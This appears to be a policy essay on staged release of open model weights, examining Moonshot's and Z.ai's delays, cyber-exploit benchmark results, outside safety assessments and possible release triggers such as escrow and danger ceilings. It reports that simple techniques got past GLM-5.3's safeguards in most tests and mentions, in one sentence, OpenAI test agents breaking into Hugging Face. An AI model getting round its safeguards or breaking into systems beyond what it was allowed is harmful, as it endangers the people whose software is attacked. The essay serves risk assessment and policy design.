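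Moonshot released the weights that day, along with a technical report and three of its tools for training models, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). A modified version of the permissive MIT licence lets people alter and fine-tune the model. The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so few amateurs could run the model at home.

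Three months later, Moonshot again took 11 days, this time between announcing K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. Two cases aren't many, but they suggest that the delays were part of a launch routine more than a response to what each model could do.

The assessment does show that government testers can produce something useful within a week of a hosted launch. They could do it partly because K3 refused so few requests. With a heavily filtered model, they would have needed Moonshot to switch the filters off, as American developers do for them. A week was also too short for a full assessment. For GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) finished its longer study 22 days after the weights came out.

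### GLM-5.3: the announcement of August 14

Z.ai gave a safety reason for its delay. It had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and according to the model card, the model's hacking skills "developed faster than we expected". The company said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards.

The table gives the results Z.ai reported for its own model and two others. The ExploitGym rows show how many of 869 exploit-writing tasks each model completed within the time limit.

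| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

News reports focused on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5. But K3, which was already open, scored only 4.5 points lower, and a high CyberGym score doesn't show that a model can find new flaws. noze.it's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026) points out that when CyberGym's researchers looked for new flaws, 759 program crashes yielded only nine confirmed flaws after human review. The exploit tests are more worrying, because GLM-5.3 was 22 points ahead of K3 on ExploitBench and completed almost three times as many ExploitGym tasks in two hours.

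Reports differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during the delay. Axios described a tiered programme that gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on the same day that the model was available through Z.ai's subscription for programmers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, lists prices from $18 a month. The most likely explanation is that subscribers got a restricted version, because Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive security functions for verified users.

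Z.ai said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's activity, and train the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals carry over to the published weights. Limiting some functions to verified users also stops working after publication, unless the developer removes those functions from the published version. Z.ai acknowledged on the day of the announcement that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

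Three days into the delay, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but Z.ai kept to its schedule. OpenAI sells competing models, and its own test agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks before his warning.

### The weights and the licence

Z.ai published the weights on August 28, exactly two weeks after the announcement. It had released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the ordinary MIT licence a day earlier.

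The licence for the large model is similar, but *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an extra clause. A company that sells access to models as a service and has more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months, counting its affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.ai before it uses GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it.

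As a safety measure, this clause covers the wrong companies. It requires a review of the largest cloud providers, which already have security teams and check their customers, but not of a small hosting company that does no checks. The clause gives Z.ai some say over the companies most able to undercut its service, so it may also have had a commercial purpose.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle than the licence. The full-precision files take up about 1.5 terabytes. On release day, Unsloth, which makes compressed copies of models, offered versions as small as 217 gigabytes, but the model loses a lot of quality at that size. Cornelißen argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford the hardware to run the model could have paid $20 for a hosted one. But a hosted model can refuse harmful requests, and its developer can close an attacker's account.

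### What Z.ai published about its tests

The model card gives GLM-5.3's scores on many coding and hacking tests and describes the test settings in detail, but it reports no safety test results. Readers can't tell from it how often the model refused harmful requests before and after the two weeks, how easily testers got round the refusals, or whether anyone tried adversarial fine-tuning. Cornelißen concluded that outsiders couldn't judge what Z.ai had achieved with the delay.

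GLM-5.3's model card repeats the 54.4% on ExploitBench that Z.ai had announced on August 14, and two government institutes later measured about 52% and 61%. The institutes used different methods, so the gap between their figures means little, but neither figure suggests that Z.ai had removed much of the model's ability to write exploits. If the extra two weeks made the downloadable model safer, it must have been through better refusals.

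### What outsiders found

CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and, according to Fasano and colleagues, described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. On September 29, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's tests, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking capability available to malicious actors but could also help defenders.

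Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments come to see open models as reckless. Its comparison also favours hosted models, which can have filters that no downloadable model can enforce. But another test supports its findings. Pogorelec reports that the security company Irregular ran the published weights through 13 simulated attacks and that the model refused none of them. It completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GLM-5.3 was the most dangerous model that anyone could download, although Epoch AI placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier at hacking.

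The results Japan's AI Safety Institute published on October 30 are the best evidence of how misleading a hurried test can be. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The records showed that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed how its software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it and ran the test again. This time GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 5.22.

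In the second run, GLM-5.3 ran its own code on the target for seven of the 41 flaws, and for an eighth it gained control of which instruction the program would run next. Neither GLM-5.2 nor K3 had run its own code for any of the flaws. The whole run cost an estimated $679, or about $85 for each of the eight successes. The Batch's article had cited K3's failure to run any code as a sign that the alarm about open models might be exaggerated, but GLM-5.3's results made that argument much weaker.

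The Japanese institute adds that it tested the browser's code engine by itself, without the barriers that protect a real browser, and that the model may have seen published analyses of these flaws during training. Irregular found a similar problem in a separate test, where the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. GLM-5.3 had used memorized code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Such memorization can also help a real attacker, at least when the target uses well-known code, but these results are weaker evidence of how the model would perform on unfamiliar software.

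If an assessor with a two-week deadline had stopped at 0.61, it would have reported that GLM-5.3 was worse at writing exploits than the model whose weights Z.ai had already opened. The table shows how long the published assessments took.

| Assessment | Days after hosted launch | Days after the weights |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 days before |
| CAISI on GLM-5.3 | 34 | 20 |
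| Anthropic on GLM-5.3 | 46 | 32 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute on GLM-5.3 | 77 | 63 |

If CAISI had started on August 14 and needed the same 20 days, it would have finished on September 3, six days after the weights came out, though assessors might have worked faster if the decision had depended on them. A four-week delay would have been long enough for CAISI but not for the Japanese institute, which was still publishing results for GLM-5.2 on October 2. At that point, five weeks after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, the institute reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent.

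### What defenders gained

With Commey's illustrative rates, a two-week window gives defenders about a 9% chance of finishing their repairs before attackers have the model. Z.ai's figures also suggest that most repairs were unfinished. Before the announcement, researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies had worked with Z.ai to look for flaws in real software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* reports that they found 2,436 in 269 projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. According to news.baeke.info (2026), Z.ai's public ledger listed 53 of these as disclosed and 2,383 as still under embargo, with their details kept private.

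Many of the 2,383 embargoed flaws were probably still unpatched on August 28, when anyone with enough hardware could download the model and look for them again. Two weeks is far less than the 52 days that vendors averaged under Project Zero's deadline, and volunteers fell well behind during Project Glasswing. An attacker would have to choose the right project and wouldn't know what Z.ai's partners had found, but would be more likely to find the same flaws with the same model than with another method.

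The severity of the flaws is uncertain too. Axios reports that Z.ai considered over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, whereas news.baeke.info reports 1,097 of medium to high severity. Axios also attributes the discoveries to Z.ai's "GLM models", so earlier versions may have found some of them.

The search before August 14 almost certainly helped defenders more than the two weeks that followed. Z.ai's partners had the model, or something close to it, more than 14 days before the public did. Z.ai also launched Open Source Shield, which audits selected open-source projects and gives their maintainers access to a model for defensive work. The programme can continue after the release, and it helps some of the volunteers who lacked access to Mythos Preview.

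### The case for Z.ai's delay

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights. He saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open models. Wagner isn't fully independent, since Concordia AI published a risk framework with Z.ai three months later. But his claim about the lack of precedent is plausible, because Casper and colleagues had found no mention of staged deployment in the documentation of popular 2025 models.

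Z.ai was also unusually frank. It published scores showing that its model had become much better at writing exploits, said it had not expected this, and admitted it would lose control of the weights. A company that wanted to avoid attention could have described GLM-5.3 as a coding model and released it on the first day. Cornelißen thinks the most newsworthy fact is that a company known for quick releases postponed one for this reason. The delay also had little downside for users.

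Two weeks may also have been about as long as Z.ai could wait, because developers of open models compete for the same users and K3 was already available. If critics treat a short safety delay as worthless, the next company may not delay at all. But praising the delay without asking for test results would teach companies that announcing a safety review is enough.

### Which rules the two delays followed

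Moonshot's rule was to release K3's weights 11 days after the hosted launch, with no other conditions. The rule was easy to check, and Moonshot kept to it, but the date didn't depend on how dangerous K3 was.

Z.ai's delay was also mostly a calendar rule, though it looks more like a decision based on evidence. Its conditions were to complete the security assessments and strengthen the safeguards, which are tasks rather than results to reach. Z.ai could have finished late, but it had named no score or bypass rate that would have kept the weights closed. It could have met the assessment condition even with terrible results.

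The delay was somewhat like a clean-record rule, since Z.ai monitored hosted use during it, but the company didn't say what kind of incident would stop the release. The catch-up rule would have kept GLM-5.3's weights closed, because no open model had come close to its exploit scores. K3 would have failed the catch-up rule for the same reason, but by a smaller margin.

Z.ai could have set a better condition using its public ledger, which counts the flaws it has found and how many it has disclosed. It could have promised to publish the weights once vendors had fixed, say, 80% of the serious flaws. That would have tied the delay to finished repairs, much as Commey proposes, and let outsiders follow the progress. A few slow vendors could then have held up the release indefinitely, so Z.ai would also have needed a release deadline, perhaps 90 days after it reported the last flaw.

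## The four rules applied to one model, and how to combine them

A promise to publish once vendors have fixed most of the flaws, or at a deadline if they haven't, combines two triggers. Such a combination can work quite differently from either trigger alone, which is easiest to see by working out the dates for one real model. This section uses Claude Fable 5 because many people have tested it and its rivals. The exercise is hypothetical, since Anthropic does not publish its models' weights and has announced no plan to open this one.

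Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). That date is day 0 in the table.

| Rule | What ends the delay | Date | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor (any stronger Anthropic model) | Launch of Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 45 |
| Successor (next model in the same line) | Launch of Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | 84 |
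| Catch-up (general ability) | Weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4, 2026 | 148 |
| Calendar (six months) | The period runs out | December 9, 2026 | 183 |
| Catch-up (hacking) | A match on Epoch AI's hacking index | None by October 16, 2026 | After 129 |
| Clean-record | Enough use without serious misuse | Unknown | Unknown |

### Six months, with an interruption

Even the calendar date is open to argument. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted sibling, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30 and access returned on July 1.

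The six-month delay ends on December 9 if the suspension counts toward it, on December 28 if the 19 days are excluded, and on January 1, 2027 if the delay starts over when access returns. Excluding the suspension makes sense if the delay is meant to give defenders time or reveal misuse, since neither can happen while the model is switched off. But attackers keep looking for substitutes during a suspension. A developer should decide at launch how to count suspensions, because otherwise it could later claim that any outage had paused the delay.

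### Two possible successors

Claude Opus 5 came out on July 24 and scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, against 60 for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) called them effectively tied. Opus is a cheaper line of models, so Anthropic could reasonably have denied that Opus 5 replaced Fable 5. But the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* described Opus 5 as better at many tasks, so a company eager to publish the weights could have called it a successor.

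Fable 5.1 is a much clearer case. It went on general sale on September 1, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Artificial Analysis gave it 66 points that day, against 62 for Fable 5. A required lead of two points would have excluded Opus 5 but not Fable 5.1, and a required lead of five points would have excluded both.

Neither launch made the old model safer to open. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Artificial Analysis' launch report of June 9, 2026. Customers get Fable 5 with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model, but those safeguards aren't part of the weights, so opening Fable 5 would in effect have opened Mythos 5. On September 1, the best open model at writing exploits, GLM-5.3, was still far behind Mythos 5, so the successor rule would have given attackers a much better tool than any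 they could already download.

### A tie between two versions of an index

By one comparison, open models had caught up with Fable 5 even before September. When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28 (day 80), the Chinese technology site IT之家 repeated the company's claim that the model's score of 60 on the Intelligence Index put it level with Fable 5. By August 28, Kimi K3, whose weights came out on July 27 (day 48), also had a score of 60.

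Fable 5's score of 60 came from an earlier version of the index. On that version, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave K3 a score of 57. In August the company changed the index, including the models that grade some of the answers. On the new version, K3 scored 60 and Fable 5 scored 62. The open models trailed Fable 5 on both versions, by three points in July and two in August.

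The catch-up rule would have fired on day 48 if the developer had accepted a three-point gap. In September, after two more revisions to its index, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 50 and still ranked it above every open model. Artificial Analysis had given private tests more weight, partly to prevent gaming.

The Progress Index, which makes scores from different periods comparable, gives a later date. By Raschka's figures, K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, so it matched the frontier of late April, well before Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of Fable 5.1, so it had already passed Fable 5 when its weights came out on November 4.

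If the rule also required a second match from another developer, Amazon's Ergo might have met that requirement on December 1. Ergo scored 323, a level Fable 5 was the first to reach, though Fable 5 may have scored slightly higher. Waiting another 90 days for outsiders to check both matches would move the release to March 1, 2027.

All these scores for Fable 5 measure the hosted service, which includes safeguards as well as the model. During its launch tests, Artificial Analysis recorded that the safeguards sent about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to Claude Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 would have done better on some of those tasks, its weights are more capable than the score suggests, and an open model could match the service without matching the weights. To measure the model alone, an assessor would have to repeat the tests with the safeguards off.

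Measuring hacking skill gives a later date still. In mid-October, Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by six to seven months, which puts GLM-5.3 at a level that closed models had reached before Fable 5 existed. If that lag held, open models would reach Fable 5's level between about December 9 and January 9. K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on November 4, matched Fable 5 in network tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute. But those tests don't settle whether it matched Fable 5 at writing exploits, and there is no good evidence that any open model had done so.

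### What a clean record would need

Nobody outside Anthropic can work out a clean-record date, because it depends on how many sessions Anthropic searched and how much misuse its search would have found. The example rule for a hosted model required six months of general sale and another 90 days for late discoveries, so the earliest the date could be for Fable 5 is March 9, 2027, or March 28 if the suspension doesn't count.

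The record would also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the safeguards send many biology and security questions to other models, so the riskiest requests may never have reached Fable. Anthropic also updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, so the model answered more biology questions afterward. An assessor should therefore treat the periods before and after the update separately.

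Storage is another problem. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and some customers can opt for no storage. If a victim reports an attack in the third month, the relevant session may already have been deleted. To use a clean-record rule, a developer would have to keep records longer, which many customers would dislike.

The rule would also have to specify whether distillation counts as serious misuse. The weights might never be released if an unproven accusation, like the one that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, could restart the count.

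### Requiring both triggers, or either

A cautious developer can wait until two triggers have both fired, and a permissive one can open the weights when either has. If the triggers for Fable 5 were a successor in the same line and another model matching its general ability, the cautious developer would open the weights on November 4 and the permissive one on September 1.

Suppose each trigger has a 10% chance of firing too early and a 10% chance of never firing. If their errors are independent, combining them has these effects:

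| Outcome | One trigger | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights come out too early | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| The weights never come out | 10% | 19% | 1% |

Requiring two rules to be met before release is attractive for a dangerous model, because publishing too early is the worse mistake. But the rules fail independently only if the same party can't cause both to fail. A developer controls when its next model launches and how hard it searches for misuse, so combining a successor rule with a clean-record rule adds little protection. Combining a fixed date with a catch-up test is much better, because the developer can't make the date arrive sooner and has less influence over other companies' models.

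Each version also makes some kinds of cheating easier. If both triggers must fire, a developer can no longer publish early just by giving a new version number to a slightly retrained model. But a developer that wants to keep its weights closed needs to block only one trigger, for instance by never calling any model a successor. If either trigger is enough, blocking one won't keep the weights closed, but a developer can publish early by making just one trigger fire too soon.

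### A minimum, a deadline and a ceiling

A minimum period combined with a capability test is also a way of requiring two triggers, but with a date early enough that the test usually decides. If the minimum is 90 days, the release day is

release day = max(90, day of the match)

For Fable 5, the minimum ends on September 7, so a general match on day 148 would still mean opening the weights on November 4. The minimum matters when the test goes wrong. A company eager to open Fable 5 could have cited the two scores of 60 on August 28. The minimum would have left ten days for others to point out that the scores came from different versions of the index.

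However, it wouldn't correct a test that measures the wrong skill. Mythos 5's skill at writing exploits is one of the main reasons to withhold these weights, so the test should cover that skill. If the release depends on that test, it has no date yet.

A maximum period puts a limit on this kind of open-ended wait. When it runs out, the developer must either publish the weights or justify keeping them. If the maximum for Fable 5 were six months, Anthropic would have to do one or the other on December 9. To justify keeping the weights, it could point out that no open model had matched Mythos 5 at writing exploits, but network attacks would be a weak argument because the British institute published its results for K3.1 Pro the day before.

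A developer could satisfy this requirement with the same vague paragraph every year. The justification should therefore name the dangerous skill, include new test results that an assessor has checked, and expire after, say, 90 days. A developer that wants to wait could still search for another test on which its model leads, so it should have to choose from the skills it named at launch, unless it has found a serious new danger.

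An absolute danger ceiling, such as a ban on opening any model that can break into a well-defended company network unaided, overrides all the dates in the first table. If Fable 5 were above the ceiling, the developer could release its weights only after defences had improved enough to bring the model below it, or after raising the ceiling for reasons that outsiders could examine.

The ceiling needs precise wording. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2's abilities as advanced enough that people could misuse them for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons. That is a sensible reason for safeguards on a hosted model, but it is too vague for a ceiling. A developer that wants to keep its weights closed could say the same of nearly any strong model, and one that wants to publish could argue that misuse is only a possibility. A named test with a pass mark leaves less room for either argument.

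| Combination | Date for Fable 5 | Gaming it makes harder | Gaming it makes easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor and general match | November 4, 2026 | Rushing out a token successor | Blocking either trigger |
| Successor or general match | September 1, 2026 | Stalling one trigger | Rushing either trigger |
| 90-day minimum and a match at writing exploits | None yet | Citing a flattering general score | Stalling by disputing each match |
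| The same, with a justification due after six months | December 9, 2026, unless justified | Waiting indefinitely without explanation | Searching for new reasons to wait |
| Any of these under a danger ceiling | None while the model is above it | Using a rival's reckless release as an excuse | Setting the ceiling too high or too low |

The deadline and the ceiling can conflict, so the developer has to say which takes priority. The ceiling should take priority, because the developer can still release the weights after missing a deadline. But when the deadline arrives, the developer should still have to show that the model is above the ceiling.

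### What happens if nobody acts

The rule needs a default in case the deadline passes and the assessor hasn't reported, or the developer has gone bankrupt or said nothing. If the default is to keep withholding the weights, a developer can break its promise by doing nothing, but if the default is to publish them, a missed email could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

Let p be the chance that the model is still too dangerous to open. Let H be the cost of wrongly publishing it and W the cost of wrongly withholding it until the next review. Releasing by default is better on average if pH is less than (1 − p)W, which is the same as

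p < W/(W + H)

If a wrong release does 20 times as much harm as another six months of unnecessary withholding, silence should mean release only if p is below about 5%. An ordinary chatbot that several open models already beat would easily meet this condition. Fable 5 would be unlikely to meet it in December 2026, because no open model matches it at writing exploits.

The default can change over time. If no one acts, the weights should stay withheld during the minimum period and be released after the maximum period, but only if an assessor has already found the model below the ceiling. A developer might avoid release by never arranging the test, so the contract should let the assessor run it without the developer's help. The assessor would need access to a copy of the weights.

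### Escrow and dated licences

Escrow means leaving something with a third party that must hand it over when agreed conditions are met. On launch day, the developer would deposit the weights and publish their hash. The third party would release the weights once the assessor confirmed that the conditions were met. If the agreement made release the default, the third party would also release them if the date passed without a decision from the assessor. The developer could not stop the release by changing its mind.

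To protect the extra copy from theft, the developer can encrypt the file and divide the key among five organisations, so that any three of them can unlock it but two can't. If each organisation has an independent 5% chance of losing its share to a thief, a thief who also stole the encrypted file would have about a 0.1% chance of opening it, compared with 5% if one organisation held the whole key. Dividing the key this way also prevents one or two reluctant organisations from blocking a release. It doesn't protect the developer's own copy, which is probably easier to steal because the developer has to keep using it.

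The escrow instructions also need to cover legal orders. If a release of Fable 5 had fallen due on June 20, the key holders would have had to publish a model that the government had just barred foreign nationals from using. A government order should pause the countdown to release until the order is lifted, but a developer's request for more time should not. A developer might then lobby for an order against its own model, so it should have to disclose any contact with officials about the release.

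A dated licence is cheaper, but it works only if another company already holds the weights. For example, Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Google manages one version of the service on its own cloud. If such a cloud company has a copy, its contract should require it to publish the weights on a fixed date, rather than just allow it to, because it would have little reason to publish them if it earns money from selling access.

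Either arrangement gives the developer less freedom to react to new dangers. If the developer found a serious flaw in month five, it would need an emergency stop, which the key holders should grant only with the assessor's agreement and for a limited time, perhaps 30 days. These limits are needed because a developer that insists on an unlimited power to stop the release has committed itself to little.

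### The rules side by side

The last row below combines a 90-day minimum delay, a requirement that another model match this one on the dangerous skill, a deadline for justifying further delay, and a limit on danger that overrides the other three.

| Rule | How measurable is the trigger? | How easy is it to game? | How easily can outsiders check it? | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Very, once the developer defines the starting event | Hard, except by choosing the start, the pauses or the file | Very easily | Too early for unusually dangerous models, too late for ordinary ones |
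| Successor | Fairly, if the rule names a test and a margin | Easy, because the developer controls its launches and version numbers | Easily for the launch, less so for "stronger" | Too early when launches are frequent; never if they stop |
| Catch-up | Fairly for general ability, poorly for rare dangerous skills | Moderately easy, mostly through the choice of test and margin | Easily for open models, but only with access for the withheld one | Too early with a general index, too late with small or strict tests |
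| Clean-record | Poorly, because the chance of detecting misuse is uncertain | Easy, by searching badly or defining incidents narrowly | Hardly at all without the logs | Too early when monitoring is weak |
| Combined | Only as well as the dangerous skill | Harder, if an assessor controls the tests and the escrow | Easily for the dates, but only with access for the tests | Too late, especially if the developer keeps finding reasons to wait |
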